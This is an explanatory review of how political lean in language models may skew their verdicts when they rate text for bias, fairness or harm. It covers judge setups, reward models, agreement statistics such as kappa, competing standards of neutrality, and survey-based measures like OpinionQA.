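# Political lean in language models that rate fairness, bias and harm

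## What language-model raters do and where political lean could enter

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People first used them mainly to write, and now also use them to judge writing. For example, a platform might ask a model whether a post is hateful, a political scientist might ask whether an article slants left, and an AI company might ask whether another model's answer treated both parties fairly. Informed people disagree along party lines on many such questions, and a judgment on one of these is called a contested verdict. The models' own answers to political questions are closer to some groups' views than to others', more often to those of the left. Whether this affects their verdicts is a separate question and harder to test.

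A model rater, or judge, is a language model asked to score or label a text against a stated criterion. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model receives criteria or a rubric along with the material to evaluate. The whole prompt can be short. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024), Lin, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a news article, told it to choose one label from "left", "right", "center" and "uncertain", explained each label in a phrase, and asked for only the label, on a new line.

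A user might prompt a language model to rate the statement "universities should admit students by test scores alone" for bias, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme), and to reply with a number. The user could then replace "bias" with "fairness" or "harm" and have the same statement rated again. The model might reply with a 2, which doesn't show how it reached that rating.

How a rater's score is used depends on who asked for it. In moderation, it may decide whether a post stays up. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model for this work that takes a developer's written policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Traditional moderation classifiers are not given the policy and instead learn a boundary from thousands of labelled examples. Researchers use the scores as data. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political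 Content Exposure on Facebook*, used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to sort about 187 million posts into political and non-political, and then to place the political ones on a left–right scale from 0 to 100. Raters also test other models. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat rival countries, a judge model reads pairs of answers and scores each pair from 0 to 3 on five dimensions of bias. A skew in the rater is hardest to notice in this last use, because people are relying on the rater to find skew in other models.

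### Lean, recognition and skew

A model leans politically if its own answers to political questions are systematically closer to one side's answers than to the other's. The term describes a pattern in output, whether or not the model holds opinions. To find the lean on admissions, a researcher would ask the model whether it agrees with the test-scores statement and compare its reply with what Democrats and Republicans say. Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 10,441 American adults and found that 47% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats wanted test scores to be a major factor in admissions. "Alone" is much stronger than "major factor", so the statement probably goes further than most Republicans would, as well as most Democrats.

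Recognizing that a statement is more likely to come from the right is a skill, and recent models are good at it. Zaman and colleagues tested Llama on matched left and right statements, which it told apart 98% of the time, and on statements from a Pew survey of Harris and Trump supporters, where its accuracy was 84.5%. The matched statements may be easier because GPT-3.5 wrote them as deliberate contrasts. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 classified political tweets better than expert coders did. Finer gradations are harder. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three models and three human volunteers placed 100 texts on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The two sets of averages correlated at 0.626, a clear relationship that still leaves plenty of room for disagreement over single texts.

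Verdict skew is a systematic tendency of a rater's verdicts to favour one political side, measured against a stated standard, though people also disagree about which standard is right. If a rater gives a 3 for bias to both the test-scores statement and its mirror image, "universities should ignore test scores altogether", the rater is harsh. If the mirror image gets a 1 instead, and the same gap turns up across many such pairs, the rater is skewed under the standard of even-handedness, which requires the same treatment of matched texts from opposite sides. Random inconsistency is a separate problem. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests models as sentencing judges, distinguishes it from bias and reserves "bias" for a systematic shift in one direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* offers a statistical way to separate these effects by modelling each score as a function of properties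 of the grader and the graded item. Political skew would then appear as an interaction, meaning that the grader's severity changes with the politics of the text.

A model's lack of skill can look like political lean, because a model that reads one side's prose less well will make lopsided errors. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 100% as perfect) of only 26.2% on one set of news articles. They asked whether lack of skill or an inherent lean explained this, then proceeded on the assumption that it was lean.

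### Where a model's lean comes from, and how to change it

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further on instructions or human feedback to produce a tuned model. Most raters are tuned models, since a base model may continue a prompt without following it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which base models leaned somewhat right and moved left after tuning. Tuning is therefore an obvious possible source of political lean in raters.

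Much tuning relies on a reward model, a model that developers train to score responses and whose scores they use to train another model. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard formula, in which $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^1)}}{e^{r(x,y^1)} + e^{r(x,y^2)}}$$

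If a reward model scores an answer attacking test-only admissions 2 and an answer defending them 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the attack 73% of the time. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the attack. The reward model is therefore a rater too, and any skew in its scores can pass into the chatbot.

Reward models appear to lean in different directions depending on the test. Fulay and colleagues gave three public reward models 13,855 matched pairs of statements, and all three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, though the order reversed on taxation. Elle put questions from Pew surveys to seven reward models and found that they aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education, a group not usually associated with left-leaning views. The two studies have at least two reward models in common, so the choice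 of test probably explains much of the difference.

A persona prompt, which instructs a model to answer as a described person such as a conservative voter, changes the model's apparent politics without training. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave models personas from the corners of a two-axis political questionnaire and had them classify 10,000 statements as hate speech or not. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5% of the statements under authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% under libertarian-left ones. Accuracy barely changed (78.9% against 77.9%) because some of the extra flags were correct and others were false alarms. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) reports minimal effects on material that mixes images and text, so the size of the shift may depend on the task and the model.

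### Four routes from lean to verdict

One way a tuned model's left lean could affect its rating of the test-scores statement is through its interpretation of the criterion. "Fair" can mean that everyone faces the same rule, in which case admission by test scores is about as fair as a procedure can be. It can also mean that everyone has a comparable chance, in which case much depends on who could afford a tutor. Pew Research Center's *Perceived impacts of factoring race and ethnicity into college admissions* (2023) shows a wide partisan gap in how people apply the word. Among Republicans, 70% said that considering race makes admissions less fair, while Democrats split almost evenly, with 33% saying more fair and 30% less fair. The survey asked about race, not tests, but the same two ideas of fairness seem to be at work. A careful prompt would define the term, but this may help less than one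 would hope. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which model judges frequently used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's.

Political lean can also enter through a rater's beliefs about facts, most plainly when the criterion is harm. To rate the statement for harm, a rater needs some view of what would happen if universities followed it, such as whether they would admit better-prepared students or mostly richer ones. *Higher Standards, Higher Completion Rates*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, calls test scores an essential tool for checking that applicants are ready for college, but also says that scores should not be the only factor. The public disagrees about such facts as well as about values. In the 2023 Pew survey, 55% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats said that considering race leads colleges to accept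 less qualified students.

Models may also associate truth with political lean. Fulay and colleagues trained another set of reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the explicitly political items they found in the training data. In 11 of 12 cases, these models still gave higher rewards to left-leaning statements. Differences in style explained little of this preference in three of the four datasets, and its cause is still unknown. Lean that enters this way is also harder to call skew, because on a factual question one side may be right.

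The speaker is a third place where political lean could enter. The test-scores statement has no author, but a user could put "a Republican senator said" in front of it. This party cue leaves the statement's wording unchanged, so any change in the score comes from associations with the speaker. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) varied the political names in fixed sentence templates and found that the models' sentiment labels shifted with the name, more so in larger models. In the *Poli-Bias* check, by contrast, hiding the countries' names from the judges changed their scores only slightly. The names may have had less influence there because the judges had to score each dimension separately and support every score with quotations, or because judging countries differs from judging politicians.

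Lean could also enter through the point on the scale that a rater treats as neutral. If a model's neutral point is left of centre, it will rate a moderate text as right-wing and a mildly left-wing text as balanced. GPT-3.5 showed something like this in the study by Lin and colleagues, where it labelled about 60% of the left-leaning articles in one dataset "center" and did so less often with right-leaning ones. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found an offset in the opposite direction. Three judge models scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5 respectively, so the judges rated the balanced text as mildly left-wing. The test used only one text of each kind, and the scale combines ten trait scores under fixed weights, so the offset could come from the weights or the balanced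 text as easily as from the judges. Still, anyone who took zero as neutral on this scale would misread a score of +15.

### What agreement statistics can detect

Khetan and Khetan chose their three judges to cover a range of political leans, and across the benchmark the judges agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Let two raters mark 100 statements as "biased" or "not biased". Each marks 20 as biased, and 12 of these are the same statements. They agree on those 12 and on the 72 that neither marks, so raw agreement is 84%. But two raters who each flagged 20% at random would already agree on $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 68\%$. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the raters cover:

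$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The gap between 84% and 0.5 is typical. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every model. For ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, as Khetan and Khetan did. It counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

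Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and allows for missing labels. Researchers commonly treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.726 between humans and models on which way the propositions of a political questionnaire lean, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.787, so even that result is only slightly above the minimum.

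No agreement statistic detects a skew that all the raters share. In the worked example, if the 12 statements both raters marked all came from Republicans, and a fair reader would have marked none of them, kappa would still be 0.5. Correlation doesn't detect a constant shift either. If a rater places every text one point too far left, its correlation with human scores doesn't change. In *PoliticsBench*, the three judges agreed almost perfectly on the offset, as their scores for the balanced text had a standard deviation of only 1.59 around that +15.5.

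### Why a lean in survey answers does not prove skewed verdicts

A rating task differs from a survey question in that the model applies a given criterion to a text instead of giving its own answer. If a moderation policy says to flag only slurs and threats, a competent rater will pass the test-scores statement, however it would have answered a question about admissions. A vaguer instruction, such as "flag harmful content", leaves all four routes open, and they can affect ratings differently. A left-leaning model might give the statement a low score for fairness but a middling score for bias if its tuning has made it wary of political topics. A model with no measurable lean can also produce skewed verdicts if it understands one side's writing poorly.

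Some direct evidence suggests that a model's political lean on one task does not reliably carry over to another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions with those of 184 members of parliament. Agreement was highest with members on the left and fell steadily toward the right. But when nine leading models were asked to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, this left lean did not predict their votes, which looked centrist and varied with the language of the question. This does not show that models are even-handed as raters, because rating is a different task from voting. Two of the models voted No on 83–94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, so a researcher who tested only the conservative ones would have wrongly recorded a strong left lean.

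## What would count as an unbiased verdict

Verdicts can be skewed only relative to a standard, so anyone who tests a rater has to choose one. There are four main candidates, and whether a rater counts as biased can depend on which one is used.

### The four standards

By one standard, a rater is unbiased if its verdicts match the public's. If 60% of Americans would call a post biased, the rater would call it biased 60% of the time or report the 60%. But someone has to decide which public to match, and the choice can change the verdict. In *A Tale of Two Tweets*, participants as a whole judged anti-Black tweets more harshly than anti-White ones, but on several measures only the Black participants made a clear distinction, so a rater that matched the overall average would match neither group.

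The public can also be wrong. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed false headlines to 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. The respondents still rated 20% of the headlines as somewhat or very accurate. A model that copied their ratings would call a false headline accurate about one time in five.

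An unbiased verdict could instead be one that matches expert judgment or established facts. This standard works well for a post that gives the wrong date for an election. It works less well when people suspect the experts of leaning to one side, because they will then suspect any rater that agrees with them. Training for truth doesn't guarantee even treatment either. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained for truth mostly favoured left-leaning statements.

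The swap standard applies even-handedness to pairs of texts that differ only in their political side. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give a formal version for identity groups. If $f(x)$ is the score for a text $x$, and $x'$ is the same text with the group changed, then the rater passes if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

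for every such pair, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. They wanted to fix classifiers like one that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Some AI companies now test chatbots in a similar way, with paired political prompts.

The swap standard doesn't specify how strict a rater should be, so a rater that flags everything meets it. In the survey by Appel and colleagues, Republicans wanted to remove about 34% of the false headlines, whichever party the headlines helped. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of those that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped Democrats. The Republicans meet the swap standard and the Democrats miss it by 11 points, but a platform can't use that result to decide whether to remove a third of false headlines or three quarters.

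Finally, a rater could aim for verdicts that both sides see as fair. Community Notes, which X uses to label misleading posts, takes roughly this approach. Users propose notes, and an algorithm publishes a note only if people with differing perspectives rate it helpful, as Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) explain in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. A weakness of this standard is that people can perceive bias even when no one finds evidence of it. *When do we care about political neutrality* recounts how, in 2016, a former Facebook worker claimed that colleagues suppressed conservative news in the site's "trending" section. Facebook reported that its own investigation had found no evidence of bias, but it still reduced the role of human judgment in the section.

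### A case where the standards conflict

Suppose that supporters of party A write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false, and supporters of party B write 1,000, of which 200 are false. A rater that flags only the false posts, and all of them, makes no mistakes. But B's supporters receive twice as many flags as A's, and may well conclude that the rater is biased against them.

The platform could require the rater to flag 150 posts from each party. A has only 100 false posts and B has 200, so the rater would wrongly flag at least 50 of A's true posts and miss at least 50 of B's false ones. With a quota of 100 each, it would miss at least 100 of B's false posts, and with a quota of 200 each, it would wrongly flag at least 100 of A's true ones. Every equal quota from 100 to 200 produces at least 100 errors, and quotas outside that range produce more. Within the range, changing the quota only shifts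 the balance between wrong flags on A's posts and misses among B's.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this in general. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of posts that are false on each side. If a rater flags the same share $q$ of both, its error rates satisfy

$$\text{Err}_A + \text{Err}_B \ge |q - p_A| + |q - p_B| \ge |p_A - p_B|$$

The first step holds because a rater that flags too many or too few posts must make at least as many mistakes as the excess or shortfall. The second step is the triangle inequality. In the invented case, the two errors of 0.05 add up to 0.10, which equals the gap between 0.20 and 0.10, so no equal quota can do better than 150.

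Even without a quota, real raters make mistakes, and this creates another conflict between measures of fairness. Suppose party A has 100 false posts and 900 true ones, party B has 200 false and 800 true, and a rater catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones for each party. It flags 170 of A's posts, 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, and 240 of B's, 160 correctly and 80 wrongly. A's supporters can complain that most of the flags against them are mistakes (53%, against 33% for B), and B's supporters can complain that they get more flags. Both are right, even though the rater has the same error rates for both parties. Zhao and Gordon cite a proof by Chouldechova that when the underlying rates differ, an imperfect yes-or-no rater can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

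The accurate rater in this example satisfies the swap standard because it flags the same false claim whether a supporter of A or a supporter of B posts it. A rater can therefore be even-handed in this sense and still have very unequal totals for the two sides. People who use "even-handed" to mean "equal totals" are asking for a different standard.

### Unequal outcomes under neutral rules

Americans have argued about a real version of this case. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, JD Vance has attributed disparities in social media enforcement to political bias. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarizes a *Nature* study by Mosleh and four colleagues that offers another explanation. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden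 one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

The researchers then looked at which news sites these users had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Politically balanced groups of laypeople rated them too, because critics might say that fact-checkers lean left. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) quotes the study's finding that political orientation was "not a unique predictor of getting suspended". Roughly, knowing a user's politics did little to improve predictions of suspension once the researchers had accounted for other factors.

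This is good evidence that a gap in suspensions doesn't prove bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter was unbiased, as Mosleh acknowledges. The users were also unusually political, and the ratings apply to whole sites rather than individual posts.

Renault and colleagues avoid that last problem by using Community Notes, where people assess individual posts. They examined 218,382 notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Among the notes that reached "helpful" status, 2.3 times as many were on posts by Republicans as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more in a random sample of tweets, so volume doesn't explain the gap. The exact ratio is less certain, because a language model, GPT-4o mini, helped classify some posters by party. Two methods that rely only on users' social connections gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

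A larger share of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts won agreement from both sides (10.4%, against 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts). If left-leaning volunteers were simply proposing more notes on Republicans' posts, one would expect that share to be smaller. Agreement between people who usually disagree doesn't prove that a note is right, but this gap is hard to attribute to one-sided raters, so a standard of acceptance by both sides can also produce unequal totals.

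If a language model flags more posts from one party, a researcher can't call it skewed without knowing how many posts from each party deserved a flag.

### Disputes about "false" and "harmful"

Critics can reply that the argument takes the word "false" for granted, since the counts of 100 and 200 in the invented case depend on how it is defined. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* defines misinformation broadly enough to include half-truths and selective information, and notes that researchers still debate whether to judge it by evidence, expert opinion or signs of manipulative technique. A post that gives a correct crime statistic without context might be misinformation by one of these tests and not by another. If whoever writes the definition counts B's favourite half-truths but overlooks A's, the count of 200 is skewed, and so is a rater that reproduces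 it perfectly.

The balanced panels in the study by Mosleh and colleagues are a partial answer, because they show that the result doesn't depend on the fact-checkers' politics. But both halves of a panel could still distrust an unfamiliar site whose articles are accurate.

An unbiased verdict on "harmful" is harder to define, because people who agree on the facts still disagree about what is harmful. After Appel and colleagues told all respondents that the headlines were false, Democrats said they would report 49% of them as harmful, and Republicans 27%. Republicans were also more than twice as likely to call removal censorship (65% against 29%). The gaps remained among respondents who accepted that the headlines were inaccurate. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* also reports that the parties differed over removal even among people who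 knew the relevant facts, such as that approved COVID-19 vaccines do not cause infertility.

Democrats and Republicans disagree about how harmful content must be to break a rule, and platform rules often don't settle the matter. *COVID‐19 and misinformation* describes categories such as "harmful and dangerous content" as vague and very open to interpretation. A rater that applies such a rule has to choose a threshold for harm, and no fact-checker can say which party's threshold is correct. The argument from neutral rules is therefore strong for claims that evidence can settle but much weaker for judgments of harm.

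### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral. A moderate view is still a political position, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. There are also technical obstacles, because developers train models on material from people who have political views, and a model's answers vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

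They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, based on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight techniques, mostly for chatbots, which the table adapts to raters.

| Technique | What a rater would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Give no score | Unhelpful, and skewed if the rater refuses one side more often |
| Avoidance | Describe the text without scoring it | May confuse the user or hint at a view |
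| Reasonable pluralism | Give a verdict from each reasonable viewpoint | Someone must decide which viewpoints are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Give a score and state its likely slant | The slanted score can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat similar texts and users alike | Leaves no room for what a particular user wants |
| Reflective neutrality | Score as the user would | Reinforces the user's own bias |
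| System transparency | Come with a published account of its lean | The lean remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Serve as one of several raters with different leans | Users get contradictory verdicts, and most current models lean the same way |

Uniform neutrality is close to the swap standard. In one of Fisher and colleagues' examples, a chatbot should express similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. They add that each answer might still be biased. The swap test has the same limitation, because a rater can pass it by flagging everything.

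They also discuss the objection, held by some philosophers, that a rule is neutral if it can be justified without assuming that one view of the good life is better than others. People who accept some basic values may be able to achieve this kind of neutrality, and it might be enough for many raters. A policy against threats, for example, is easy to justify to both parties. Another objection is that approximate neutrality may be undesirable. If one side's sources are less reliable, a balanced system may have to include worse information, much as the quota of 150 forced the rater to make errors.

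The impossibility argument also matters more for ratings that need a midpoint, such as placing articles on a left–right scale, than for ratings that don't, such as checking whether a post gives the correct election date. Fisher and colleagues are probably right that no midpoint is neutral.

Their own experiment shows how hard approximate neutrality is to measure. They chose a desirable technique for each type of question and had GPT-4o classify the answers of four chatbots, including itself. GPT-4o came closest to the desired behaviour. Two people checked 15 answers per dataset, with an agreement rate of 75%. GPT-4o may well have deserved its result, but the ranking depends on the researchers' preferences and on GPT-4o's classification of its own answers.

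### When the two sides are not parallel

The swap standard works only if the two texts in a pair are the same except for which side they concern. Garg and colleagues point out that they often differ in other ways. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a rater that gives both the same toxicity score is wrong about one of them. Swapping a slur can also change more than the target, because a slur against a minority may have no counterpart for the majority, or only a much milder one.

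People disagree even when the wording stays the same and only the group changes. Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Expression at the edge*, asked 3,065 American college students about a professor who made a hostile statement about a group, for example that the US would be better without them. Support for suspending or firing the professor was 33 percentage points higher when the group was Black people than when it was white people. The difference from white people was 23 points for Jewish people, 22 for Muslims and 13 for transgender people.

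Whether a rater that reproduced these gaps would be skewed depends on whether rules on offensive speech should consider the target's identity, which is a political question. In the same survey, 64% of students thought they should, because speech against marginalized groups can do more harm. Most of the others thought the rules should ignore identity. Countries also differ. The US Supreme Court has consistently rejected hate speech laws as discrimination between viewpoints, while Germany, Sweden and Spain give some groups extra protection. A strict swap test isn't neutral in this dispute, because it counts any difference based on the target's identity as bias.

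Abandoning the test would let a developer excuse any gap by claiming that the texts weren't parallel. Abramitzky and colleagues found signs that people apply their principles less consistently on issues where they have strong views, which is a reason to distrust exceptions that someone makes after seeing the results. Garg and colleagues focus on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, since a harmless sentence usually stays harmless when the group it mentions changes. They also use simple template sentences that are symmetrical by design. Similarly, political testers could ask people from both parties to approve each pair before the test, and could report results for disputed pairs separately.

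A test that changes only the speaker's name and expects the same verdict assumes that the source of a claim should not matter. Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that ignoring the source is itself a substantive policy, because who makes a claim can be evidence about whether to believe it.

### Which standard suits which question

For factual questions, the best standard is established fact, or expert judgment where the facts are hard to check. Researchers should compare a rater's error rates on each side's texts rather than how many it flags. If people distrust the experts, a politically balanced panel can check whether the result depends on the choice of experts. Agreement with the public is a poor standard here, because a rater can score well by repeating popular mistakes.

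Definitional questions, such as whether an article counts as "biased" or a post as "hateful", need a written definition before anyone can test the answers. The swap standard is most useful once that exists, because the definition determines which pairs are parallel. If a policy considers whether a word has historically been used as an insult, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should get different scores. If it covers only explicit threats, both should get the same score. People can still object to the definition, but their objection is to whoever wrote it, not to the rater.

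Value questions have no expert answer for a rater to match. A rater can instead report how a named population divides, and "49% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans would report this" is more informative than "harmful". But a platform has to either keep or remove a post, and the best standard for that decision is probably acceptance by both sides, since both have to live with the result. That standard leaves many cases unresolved. Only about 9% of the proposed notes that Renault and colleagues studied reached "helpful" status, and a post without a published note stays up unlabelled.

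Many verdicts mix questions of fact, definition and values. A fairness score for a statement about test scores, for example, depends on all three, so a researcher who wants to locate a skew should ask the rater about each separately.

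## Opinion surveys given to models and to the public

Asking a model for its opinions is the most direct way to measure its political lean, but the answers are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. Researchers can use public opinion polls for this, because pollsters have already chosen the topics, tested the wording and recorded each respondent's politics, religion and income. A researcher can ask a model the same questions and see whose answers it resembles.

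### How OpinionQA works

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the OpinionQA dataset, and later studies have borrowed much of its method. The dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, on topics from guns to personal relationships, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The researchers tested four base models and five tuned models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

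The prompt contains a question and its possible answers, each labelled with a letter. The researchers read off the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one), instead of letting it write a reply. They set aside the option to refuse and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the model's opinion distribution is 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The researchers can then compare this with the share of people who chose each answer.

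Opinion alignment is the closeness of two such distributions, averaged over a set of questions $Q$:

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N - 1}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of answer choices for a question, and $\mathcal{WD}$ is the Wasserstein distance. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between answers, and the distance is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the number of steps it moves. It can't exceed $N-1$, so alignment always falls between 0 and 1. Counting steps makes sense because most survey answers have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all".

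Suppose people's answers to a question with four options split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's split 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for people, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the model. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the two sets of totals, $0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0$, and the alignment is $1 - 1.0/3 = 0.67$.

Alignment scores are easier to interpret when compared with each other than when treated as grades. On this question, a model that has the public's views backwards scores 0.67, which may sound respectable. A model that always chose the public's favourite answer would get the same score, because 60% of people chose something else, and a model that picked answers at random would score 0.83.

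### Results from 2023

The table shows how closely four of the OpenAI models aligned with Americans of different ideologies. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are historical.

| Respondents | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
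| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The base model ada was closest to moderates, and slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, was closer to liberals than to conservatives. It scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative. On a question with four answers, a gap of 0.06 is about a fifth of the distance from one answer to the next. The gap is small, but it is an average over all the topics in the dataset, many of which probably don't divide liberals from conservatives much.

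Although text-davinci-003 leaned toward liberals, its answers were less similar to theirs than the base model davinci's were (a similarity score of 0.721 against 0.774). Similarity dropped for every group, but less for liberals than for conservatives. The main reason for the drop is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while the people in any group disagree with each other. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than his rating among Democrats. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answer instead of the full spread of answers, it matched liberals and moderates well.

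Tuning had different effects at the two companies. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, which aligned best with moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's tuned models aligned more closely with liberal, educated and wealthy people. This roughly fits OpenAI's published description of the workers who gave feedback on an earlier model, most of whom were young and had college degrees. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the workers' opinions caused the shift, since OpenAI hasn't said who rated the answers for its commercial models.

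The lean also varied by topic. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion, despite leaning liberal overall. To measure consistency across topics, the researchers found the group that each model matched best overall and calculated the share of topics on which that group was also the best match. Averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion, the share ranged from 39% to 62%. A model's answers on religion are therefore a better guide to how it will treat a text about churches than its overall lean.

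Santurkar and colleagues also tried persona prompts. They asked the models 500 contentious questions and told them in three different ways to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, for example by pretending to be a Democrat. The match with the groups' opinions improved only modestly, even though the researchers counted only the best of the three prompts for each question. Most models moved closer to all the groups by a similar amount, so a model that had matched liberals better than conservatives usually still did.

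### Models that answer at random

A serious objection to these results is that a model can appear to align with a group without having anything like an opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. Nearly all people say they have not given birth in the past year, while they split almost evenly between male and female. But a base model's answers to these two questions were about equally spread out. Models also tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. Once the researchers corrected for this by averaging over different orders of the answers, the models' choices were close to random.

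A model that answers at random will seem to align best with whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 80–20, a model that gives each answer half the time gets an alignment score of 1.0 with the first group and 0.7 with the second, whatever the question is about. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used, as well as in the census data.

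Random answers could explain why ada seemed closest to moderates, who may be more divided than people with firm ideologies. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they changed the order of the answers, but that doesn't rule them out. The objection is weaker for text-davinci-003, because a model that puts 99% of its probability on one answer is not choosing evenly among the options.

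### Newer models and American voters

More recent surveys mostly let models write an answer, and they find a lean that is hard to attribute to chance. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave 41 models 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They used the responses to build a single left–right scale, on which strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, among the most conservative models, was only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

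Most answers stayed the same when the researchers stopped asking models to pretend to be a US voter, a role that might invite stereotypes, and asked only for support or opposition (average kappa of about 0.7). Several models refused to take a position when asked to answer "as an LLM".

This single scale captures only 32% of the variation in people's answers. When Aldahoul and colleagues scored each model on each issue separately, about half of the positions were further left than the average strong Democrat, and about 3% were further right than the average strong Republican. The leftward lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, so political lean still varies by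 topic, as Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023.

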